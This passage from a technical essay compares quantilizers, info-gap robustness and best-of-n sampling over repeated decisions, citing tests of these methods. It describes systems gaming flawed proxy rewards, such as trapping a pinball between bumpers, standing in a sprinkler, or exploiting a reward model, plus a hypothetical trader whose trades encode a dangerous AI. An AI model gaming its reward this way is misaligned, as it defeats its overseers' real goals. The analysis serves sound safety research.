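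*The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to decisions that rely on a prediction, such as a forecast of demand from the weather. Limited data make the regression coefficients behind the forecast uncertain, so the paper's decision model has to withstand errors in the forecast as well as in the distribution of outcomes. The paper sets the target relative to the result a firm would expect if it trusted the forecast and optimized.

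Ma, Long and Lu (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, study a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay and has only a reference distribution. Robust optimization maximizes the seller's worst-case revenue over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of that reference. They argue that this relies on specifying the set of distributions precisely and often favours the seller at the buyer's expense. Instead, they have the seller set a revenue target and minimize the worst shortfall over all possible distributions. The seller no longer has to specify how wrong the reference distribution might be, but still needs one.

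## What happens to the guarantees over many decisions

The earlier examples each involved one choice, but a wildlife agency approves plans every year and a trading program may act every minute. A quantilizer multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q in a single choice, but can multiply it by far more over a series of choices. Info-gap analysis has a different problem, because a small error in an annual rate compounds into a large error in the final result.

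### Quantilizing two games together or separately

Taylor illustrated the problem with two independent games. In each, a player picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution γ is uniform over these numbers.

A designer could apply one quantilizer with q = 12.5 per cent to the pair of games, ranking pairs of numbers by their total. The top eighth consists of the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the quantilizer picks each of them 8 times as often as γ does. The designer could instead quantilize each game separately, so that both numbers are drawn from between 0.875 and 1. Under γ, both numbers are that high one time in 64, so the separate quantilizers pick these pairs 64 times as often. If all the hidden cost comes from these pairs, quantilizing the games together multiplies the expected cost by 8, and quantilizing them separately multiplies it by 64.

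With n rounds that are independent under γ, a designer who quantilizes each round separately gets

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ γ(a₁) × … × γ(aₙ)/qⁿ,

so the limit on expected cost is (1/q)ⁿ times the cost under γ. For ten rounds at q = 0.3, that is about 169,000.

The designer can keep the limit at 1/q by quantilizing the whole series as if it were one action, but this gives up much of the score. These are the results for ten rounds of the ten-action example:

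| Rule | Limit on expected cost, as a multiple of γ's | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate γ | 1 | 5.50 |
| Quantilize each round at q = 0.887 | 3.33 | 6.06 |
| Quantilize the whole series at q = 0.3 | 3.33 | 6.55 |
| Quantilize each round at q = 0.3 | 169,000 | 9.00 |

The earlier optimality proof shows that no rule with a limit of 3.33 can score higher than the third rule. But the third rule's advantage over imitation shrinks as the series gets longer, because good and bad draws from γ average out. Even the top 30 per cent of long series have averages close to the ordinary one. Over 1,000 rounds, the third rule would score only about 5.6 per round.

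The figure of 169,000 is a worst case, but a much less contrived harm can also become far more likely. Suppose that ten regions each choose among ten fox-control plans, and that the plan scored 10 uses a poison that also kills scavenging birds. The birds recover if up to four regions use it in the same year, but their population collapses if five or more do. If managers independently choose poison one time in ten, the chance of a collapse in any year is about 0.16 per cent. A 0.3-quantilizer in each region chooses poison one time in three, which raises the chance to about 21 per cent, or 130 times as high. Nobody could learn of this risk from one region's record, because using poison in only one region does the birds no lasting harm.

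### When costs add up across rounds

Taylor showed that separate quantilization keeps the original limit if the total cost is a sum of costs that each depend on one round:

c(a₁, …, aₙ) = c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ).

The average hidden cost in each round is at most 1/q times what it would be under γ, so the same bound holds for the total over all rounds. In ten rounds of the ten-action example with k = 0.5, the average total hidden cost is at most 5 under γ and at most 16.7 for the 0.3-quantilizer. The quantilizer's total score averages 90, so its average total after hidden costs is at least 73.3, or 7.33 per round, which is the same guarantee as for one choice.

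The harm still accumulates, even though the ratio stays the same. If a draw from γ causes a disaster one time in ten thousand, 1,000 independent draws have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one. A 0.1-quantilizer could cause a disaster one time in a thousand, which would raise the chance over 1,000 independent decisions to about 63 per cent. A designer who expects to use a quantilizer for years therefore needs a safer γ than one who expects to use it once.

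Additivity is a strong assumption because harm can come from the pattern of choices. Taylor imagined an AI system that buys or sells one Google share every minute, with a γ that makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million entries it runs the file as a program. If the trades happened to encode a dangerous AI, the computer would run it.

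If costs add up across trades, this trader's expected cost is at most twice that of γ, since γ makes each individual trade half the time. But γ would produce the complete sequence of trades with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000.

Taylor didn't expect quantilizing each choice separately to produce such a sequence. Picking the more profitable trade each minute doesn't favor trades that encode a program. The example shows that a designer can't certify a system as safe by checking its choices one at a time, because a system could pass every check and still be catastrophic.

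Taylor asked whether some weaker assumption would permit separate quantilization and still rule out this trader. One could assume that the cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m rounds. The limit is then (1/q)ᵐ, however many rounds there are. At q = 0.3, it is about 11 for harms that arise from pairs of choices and 37 for those that arise from three. This helps a designer who can argue that only a few decisions interact, but it wouldn't help with the trader, whose harm depends on a very long sequence.

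### Kosoy's penalty on states

Under the additive assumption, the rounds are separate games, but an agency's choice this year affects the options it has next year. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to such cases using Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states, such as the possible sizes of a fox population, and a set of actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

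In Kosoy's version, the hidden cost is an unknown penalty attached to each state, never negative, which the agent incurs whenever it is in that state. A reference policy takes the place of γ, and the designer trusts that the average penalty under this policy is at most k. As with a single choice, the most damaging penalty falls entirely on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy, so the guaranteed value is

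average reward − k × (largest ratio of the agent's state frequency to the reference policy's).

If later rewards count for less, these frequencies also give less weight to later visits to a state. Kosoy's agent follows the policy that maximizes this guaranteed value.

A quantilizer can keep the top fraction of γ, but Kosoy's agent can't do the same because it may have to pass through several poor states to reach a good one, so it can't visit states in whatever proportions it likes. Kosoy proved that if the importance of the future falls by a constant factor at each step, the agent can choose its action from the current state alone, although it may have to randomize. An algorithm can compute this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description. If the reference policy also depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value approaches a finite limit as the agent gives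 more weight to the distant future, so a long future doesn't by itself destroy the guarantee.

These results assume that penalties attach to individual states and add up over time. How much that excludes depends on what the states record. Suppose the agency chooses among the ten plans every year, with the usual scores as rewards and k = 0.5. If the state records only the latest plan, applying the 0.3-quantilizer every year gives a largest ratio of 3.33 and guarantees 7.33 in the long run. If the state records the last three plans, γ produces each possible state one time in 1,000, while the 0.3-quantilizer produces each of its 27 states one time in 27. The largest ratio is then 37 and the guaranteed value is about −9.5, compared with 5 for imitating γ, so Kosoy's agent would have to be much more cautious.

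A designer worried about the trader's file could make the state record every trade so far. Kosoy's assumption would then hold, but the model would need more than 2^1,000,000 states, and an algorithm whose computation is polynomial in that number would be useless. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the past could matter and leave out the rest.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which assumes a limit on the number of states with wrong rewards, also covers agents that can't remain in one state. Its general quantilizing agent picks a whole policy at random and favours policies that collect their reward from many states, because those states are very unlikely to all have wrong rewards, while a single state might. The analysis assumes that a policy's long-run state frequencies don't depend on where the agent starts. This excludes any permanent trap that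 a careful policy could avoid, so the result has little bearing on irreversible mistakes.

### How an error in a growth rate compounds

The info-gap guarantee covers every error up to ĥ however long the period is, so it doesn't weaken with each decision. But the longer a given parameter error lasts, the more it affects the outcome.

Ben-Haim (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Time-Value of Money*, considers a sum P invested for N years at an unknown but constant rate. If i₀ is the estimated rate, s is the scale of its error and r_c is the required final sum, the robustness is

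ĥ = [1 + i₀ − (r_c/P)^(1/N)]/s.

An investment with an estimated return of 12 per cent a year should grow to 3.11 times the original sum after ten years. If the error scale is 3 percentage points, allowing for an error of three times that scale reduces the return to 3 per cent a year and the final sum to 1.34 times the original, which Ben-Haim regards as the credible figure.

The same formula applies to an animal population that grows at a constant rate. Suppose 100 animals should increase by 2 per cent a year, and the estimate could be wrong by 3 percentage points in either direction:

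| Years | Predicted number | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 99 | 105 |
| 10 | 122 | 90 | 163 |
| 30 | 181 | 74 | 432 |

In the rhino study, Regan and colleagues estimated survival over 30 years directly, so their error sets didn't show how annual errors might compound.

If the managers need at least 80 animals at the end, they can tolerate an error of 22 percentage points over one year, 4.2 over ten years and 2.7 over 30. The figure never falls below 2, because with an error of 2 points the population stays at its starting size. If the requirement is above the starting number, a longer period can increase robustness instead. The managers can't rely on having 150 animals after ten years even if the estimate is exactly right, but over 30 years they can tolerate an error of 0.6 points.

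The length of the period can also change which option is more robust. Ben-Haim compares a conventional project, with an estimated return of 3 per cent a year and an error scale of 1.5 points, to an innovative one with 5 per cent and 4 points. Their robustness curves cross at a required return of about 1.8 per cent a year, below which the conventional project is more robust. An investor who needs 1.4 times the original sum after ten years needs about 3.4 per cent a year, and only the innovative project has an estimated return that high. If the investor can wait 30 years for the same sum, 1.1 per cent a year is enough, and the conventional project is more robust, at 1.25 against 0.97.

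Although the formula assumes a constant rate, its guarantee also covers rates that vary from year to year, as long as every year's rate stays within the permitted error. The worst case is then the lowest permitted rate every year, which the formula already uses. The guarantee doesn't cover a year with a larger error. An analyst who limited only the average error over the 30 years would have to allow for all of the error falling in one year. The tolerable average error would then drop from 2.7 points to 1.9, and in the worst case the population would lose 55 per cent of its animals in that year.

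In his notes, Ben-Haim also lets the possible error grow with time. For a project with uncertain revenues and costs, he increases the error scale by 10 per cent a year, so it is about 2.4 times as large in the tenth year as in the first. This is more realistic for distant forecasts, but the analyst also has to choose the growth rate without much evidence.

### Info-gap analyses of policies over time

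Researchers have applied info-gap analysis to several models that run over many periods. Schapaugh and Tyre (2013), in *Accounting for parametric uncertainty in Markov decision processes*, consider a conservation agency that buys land over time and doesn't know the transition probabilities accurately. They calculate robustness for the whole policy rather than for the decision in each state, and they require the policy to achieve a minimum expected value.

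Schapaugh and Tyre use the same kind of model as Kosoy, but they protect against errors in the transition probabilities and take the objective as given. Kosoy's approach protects against errors in the rewards, assuming the transition probabilities are known. An agency that doubted both its transition probabilities and its objective would need to combine the two approaches.

Other studies analyse population or disease models that apply their parameters repeatedly. *Integrating info-gap decision theory with robust population management* combines info-gap theory with a matrix model, which projects a population by repeatedly applying survival and birth rates. It finds that protecting the nests of the Mountain Plover, an endangered bird, probably has little effect on the population's growth rate. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* ranks tuberculosis programmes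 by their robustness to fractional errors in the parameters of a dynamic model.

Such calculations are harder when no formula gives the worst case. Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal (2013) note in *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models* that practical applications in conservation had been restricted to simple models with analytical solutions. They set out to apply the method to a complex fisheries model. An analyst who has to search for the worst case by running simulations may miss it, and the calculated robustness will then be too high.

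Long-term uncertainty doesn't always change the ranking of policies. Arnold and colleagues (2014, in Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*) studied water use and vegetation along the Kuiseb River in Namibia, where floods are erratic. Greater uncertainty about future floods worsened the results for both water supply and plant species survival, but it made little difference to how the strategies compared within each objective.

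In all these cases, managers who watch the results and change course may be able to tolerate larger errors than they could under a fixed policy. Suppose the managers of the 100 animals count them after ten years and, if the number has fallen, improve the habitat, which adds 3 percentage points to annual growth. They can then tolerate an error of 4.7 points in the annual growth rate, instead of 2.7, and still have 80 animals after 30 years. This assumes that the count is accurate and the improvement works as expected.

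Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) included learning of this kind in a study of greenhouse gas emissions. The climate may respond abruptly once emissions pass an unknown threshold, and policymakers may learn about that response over time. The researchers compared info-gap analysis with robust decision making, another method that tests policies against many possible futures, and found that the two gave similar but not identical recommendations.

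Learning helps only if people can detect the error in time to respond. A population that grew by 2 per cent a year for 25 years and then caught a fatal disease would pass the ten-year count. The file in Taylor's example would give no warning either, because the computer doesn't run it until the last trade.

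## How the methods have performed in tests

The proofs about quantilizers assume that a system draws exactly from the top fraction of γ. In practice, a system usually has to learn γ from a limited number of examples and may learn it badly. In 2019, Carey tested how well quantilizers do under these conditions, using recordings of people doing three simulated tasks.

### Three tasks with faulty rewards

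Carey gave each system a proxy reward and judged it by a different, true reward:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What a proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far to the right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean of a hopping robot | How long the robot keeps going and how far it travels | Leaned forward and fell over |
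| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | The score minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

For each quantilizer, he trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction q of the demonstrations. He compared each one with a network that copied all the demonstrations and a system that learned by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, but this wasn't a demanding test, because maximizing the proxy went badly wrong in each. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true in all three only if the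 baseline is the maximizer.

Quantilization worked in Hopper because people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to get more true reward, so the 1% of demonstrations with the most forward lean were better to copy. No guarantee applied in this test, because the proxy could understate the true reward by any amount.

Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, because the true reward could never exceed the score. Quantilization did worse than imitation there, which the guarantee allows because it only sets a minimum. But in theory, this was the task where quantilization should have done best. Carey says practice may differ from theory because the system has only samples from γ and the trained network only approximates a quantilizer.

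The proxy scores suggest that the approximation was poor in Video Pinball. A smaller q should produce a higher proxy score, as it did in Mountain Car and Hopper, but Video Pinball showed no clear trend. One possible cause is that the network had to learn pinball from images of the screen with too few examples, since the top tenth of 380 games is only 38. Hopper's 0.01-quantilizer also learned from about 38 demonstrations, but a much simpler network was enough for that task. The pinball result is therefore better evidence about learning from a few games than about the theorem.

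### A grid with one false reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had tested a simpler quantilizer two years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. This agent, described above, picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and then stays there.

They proved a limit on the agent's regret, which is the average reward it loses at each step compared with an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If at most a fraction f of the states have false rewards, a threshold of δ = 1 − √f gives

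regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)².

If one state in a thousand has a false reward, the regret is at most about 0.06.

The proof assumes that good states are plentiful. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them must be worth 0.5 or more. A fraction of at least 1 − δ then passes the threshold, so the earlier guarantee for this agent's average true reward becomes

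δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)),

and δ = 1 − √f makes this as large as possible. The agent must also be able to reach every state and remain in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to remain in any state is rare outside toy problems.

Their experiment was such a toy problem, a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and each empty tile was worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method for maximizing observed reward. The last column, calculated here for comparison, gives the expected result of an even draw from the tiles that pass the threshold:

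| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Exact even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile, and every quantilizer earned more true reward. When one tile in 25 is false, the theorem's recommended threshold is 0.8 and its lower bound on average true reward is 0.64. The agent with that threshold exceeded 0.64 with four goal tiles but earned only 0.049 with one. None of the grids had enough good tiles to satisfy the theorem's assumption, so this result doesn't refute it.

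The differences between thresholds are harder to explain, because all three admit the same tiles (the goal tiles and the false one), so an exact quantilizer would do equally well with any of them. With one goal tile, the differences are too large to be chance over 100 runs. The programmed agent evidently didn't draw evenly from the admitted tiles, so it was only roughly a quantilizer in this experiment too.

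The runs also differed a lot, which the averages don't show. With two goal tiles, the standard deviation between runs was above 0.4, because an agent that settles on a goal tile does well, while one that settles on the false tile gets almost nothing.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, a simple method related to quantilization. A model writes n answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. This is the earlier search that takes the best of several draws from γ, where γ is now the language model's ordinary output. Expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the base cost.

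If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of γ's answers, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under γ, so only the very best answers become n times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/n makes every answer in the top 1/n that much more likely, so it gets higher scores for the same limit on cost. With n = 10, best-of-n picks an answer at the 91st percentile on average, and the 0.1-quantilizer picks one at the 95th. In the ten-action example with k = 0.5, the best guarantee from best-of-n is about 6.75, at n = 4, compared with 7.33 for the 0.3-quantilizer.

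If the designer knows the root-mean-square error of the scores under γ, the limit on the expected hidden cost is much lower, at about √(n/2) times that error. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for chi-squared divergence.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same dependence on n. They divided the loss of best-of-n, relative to an ideal way of answering, into two parts. One part shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows with √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. They constructed cases in which the loss does grow this way, so a tighter proof could not eliminate this growth in general.

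Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses a chi-squared penalty. An answer whose score U(a) is above a cut-off λ gets a probability proportional to γ(a) × (U(a) − λ), and all other answers get zero. This is the weighted draw that was most robust under a limit on root-mean-square error, with λ in place of the requirement. Their experiment therefore also tests the choice a robust satisficer would make with that error set.

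They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). These are the percentage gains in accuracy over the unaided model:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best of 8,192 | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
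|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Picking the best of 8,192 answers with OASST, the smallest and weakest reward model, gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer on two of the three tasks. With the other three reward models, it improved accuracy on every task, sometimes greatly. Pessimism usually had the higher average accuracy, but Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences were not statistically significant.

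The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the paper reported pessimism at its best setting but fixed n at 8,192. On GSM8K with OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, so a smaller n would have done better.

These results also show how cautious the guarantee is. For n = 8,192, √(n/2) is 64, so if true quality runs from 0 to 1, the limit rules out nothing unless the root-mean-square error is below about 1/64, or 0.016. A developer who insisted on a guarantee would have had to give up most of the gains from the better reward models, unless those models were extremely accurate. The developer would also have avoided the losses with OASST.

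### When more selection starts to hurt

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible results of stronger selection: true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces such patterns to the highest-scoring answers. As n grows, performance depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common among them. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. About 11 per cent of all answers score above 3, and 70 per cent of these are correct. Only 0.4 per cent score above 5, and 18 per cent of these are correct. A 0.11-quantilizer would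 therefore be correct more often than a random answer, but a 0.004-quantilizer would be correct much less often.

Correct answers score 2 points higher on average, so averages wouldn't reveal the danger. The paper therefore proposes a way to estimate the risk of sampling too much from the reward scores alone. This method is designed for reward models whose scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper calls for more study of cases where incorrect answers score higher on average.

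More training data for the reward model also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers, measuring quality with a separate "gold" reward. It fits the highest gain in gold reward as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across that range, M grows 500-fold, but √(log M) grows by only about 40 per cent.

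### Chi-squared penalties over many decisions

Best-of-n makes one choice per question, but controlling traffic or insulin doses takes a long series of choices. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from a base policy in four tasks of this kind and in training a language model.

In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the glucose task, it weighted saving money on insulin above the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered.

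This table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The Kullback–Leibler penalty applies to the action chosen in each situation, as is usual for language models. The chi-squared penalty applies to the situations the system reaches as well as its actions:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
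| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, maximizing the proxy did worse than the base policy in every task. With the chi-squared penalty, which can keep a system away from unfamiliar situations but can't correct for what the proxy leaves out, it did better than the base policy in every task. The improvement was about 85 per cent of that from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task.

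The glucose results show why a limit on each choice can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at every step, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty in the table applies to situations, so it discourages the drift. The target of the penalty mattered more here than the type of divergence, since a Kullback–Leibler penalty on situations and actions did almost as well, at −48.9. In the pandemic task, a Kullback–Leibler penalty on situations alone had the best median, −10.24.

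These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the most true reward. A designer who couldn't measure true reward would have to choose the strength another way. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model. They didn't train on it directly because they found that, with enough optimization, a system could exploit it too.

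### A robot with a faulty simulator

While the reward was wrong in these tests, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when predictions of an action's result are wrong. Their simulated robot proposes n short movements, uses a physics simulator to predict the result of each, and scores the predictions for safety and progress. It carries out part of the highest-scoring movement, then repeats the process.

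The researchers put one of three faults into the simulator that made the predictions: misplaced objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, a robot arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. The robot then acted in an accurate simulator. It attempted 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand, ten times each for every combination of fault and value of n.

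| Simulator used for predictions | n | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty, average of three faults | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection still helped when the simulator was faulty. The robot kept about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

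Results were much worse in some tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, raising n from 30 to 75 in the hardest tasks near people lowered safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and raised violations from 10 to 18 per cent. This example is based on 50 runs for each value of n, and Khattar and colleagues chose it because it shows the effect clearly.

They also separated two causes of unsafe movements. Sometimes the simulator predicted a violation but the progress score outweighed it, which is a fault in the objective and can happen even with perfect predictions. At other times the simulator wrongly predicted no violation. To count these model errors, they had the robot consider only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. With misplaced objects, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161 as n went from 5 to 75. A safety filter that relies on the same faulty predictions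 can't remove these errors.

In some cases, the robot did better when it chose among 75 movements at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, than when it always took the top-scoring one. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best version of this random rule raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. The best version gave similar gains when the arm responded too strongly, but only a small gain when objects were misplaced. Under the two arm faults, choosing almost evenly among the movements lost most of the benefit of selection. These results support the quantilizer's basic idea of using an intermediate strength of selection, although the random rule was not a quantilizer and no single strength was best for every fault.

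The guarantee for a single choice is too weak to be useful over a whole run. A run can include 40 choices, so a sequence of movements could become up to 75⁴⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. The robot performed far better than that limit guarantees.

### Why a robustness calculation is not an outcome test

An info-gap analyst could use the same experiment to compare the most robust movement with the one that has the best predicted score. The comparison needs true results obtained independently of the analyst's model and error sets, because a robustness calculation shows only what follows from them. Comparing worst cases within the same sets wouldn't test outcomes either, because the way the analyst chose the more robust action makes it do better there.

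The rhino and reserve studies described earlier were not such tests, because their numbers were subjective or hypothetical. The poor results of captive breeding don't show that the new reserve would have done better. The study of greenhouse gas emissions compared the recommendations of two methods, but not their results.

An outcome test could reveal that an analyst misjudged the scale of error. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, the true scores are 10 − 5e and 8 − e, and the requirement is 7, so B is the more robust action. Suppose e varies from case to case with a standard normal distribution. B then meets the requirement 84 per cent of the time and A 73 per cent, although A's average score is 2 points higher. If the analyst had exaggerated A's uncertainty and its true score were 10 − 2e, A would meet the requirement 93 per cent of the time. That result would show that the analyst's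 scale of error was wrong, but it would not show a fault in the mathematics.

A study would need about 200 independent decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 84 and 73 per cent at the usual level of significance. No agency can reach that number by building similar dams or saving populations of rhino.

Old records can sometimes be used to test the methods without making new decisions. A reserve planner could take wildlife surveys from many regions and, using only the early surveys, choose two sets of sites in each region: the most robust sites and the sites with the best predicted result. The planner would then use the later surveys to count how many species survived in each set. This works only if surveyors kept visiting the sites that neither method chose, and if nobody used the later surveys to set the error weights.

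### What a fair comparison would measure

Researchers could compare quantilization and info-gap robustness directly on the simulated robot, because they can repeat each task and control the error. Both methods would choose from the same 75 proposed movements. The quantilizer would draw from the few with the highest scores. The info-gap rule would choose the movement that could tolerate the largest error in object positions and still meet a safety and progress requirement. The baselines would be choosing the top-scoring movement and choosing one at random.

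The researchers would have to fix q, the requirement and the scale of error before seeing any true results. They could choose these values using separate tasks, but should give both methods the same amount of data for this. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure the difference in data.

The choice of errors could decide which method performs better, because a study that used only one condition would favour the method designed for it. In one condition, objects are out of place, which gives the info-gap rule an advantage because its uncertainty sets are built for that kind of error. In a second, the arm responds too strongly, an error outside the rule's uncertainty sets. A third condition should leave a harm, such as contact with a person's hand, out of the score and make that harm rare in the base policy. A fourth should also leave the harm out of the score but make it common in the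 base policy.

Average true reward alone doesn't show whether either method achieves its purpose. Researchers should also report how often each method meets the requirement, how far it falls short when it fails, and how many times more often it causes each kind of harm than the base policy does. For the quantilizer, they should also measure the base cost, because a bad result could come from a false assumption about k or from a network that fails to draw from the top fraction.

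Detecting rare disasters would take far more runs than these experiments had. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs and a 0.1-quantilizer causes one in 1,000, the most its guarantee allows. Khattar and colleagues used 600 runs for each setting of their random rule. In that many runs, the quantilizer would have about a 55 per cent chance of causing no disaster.
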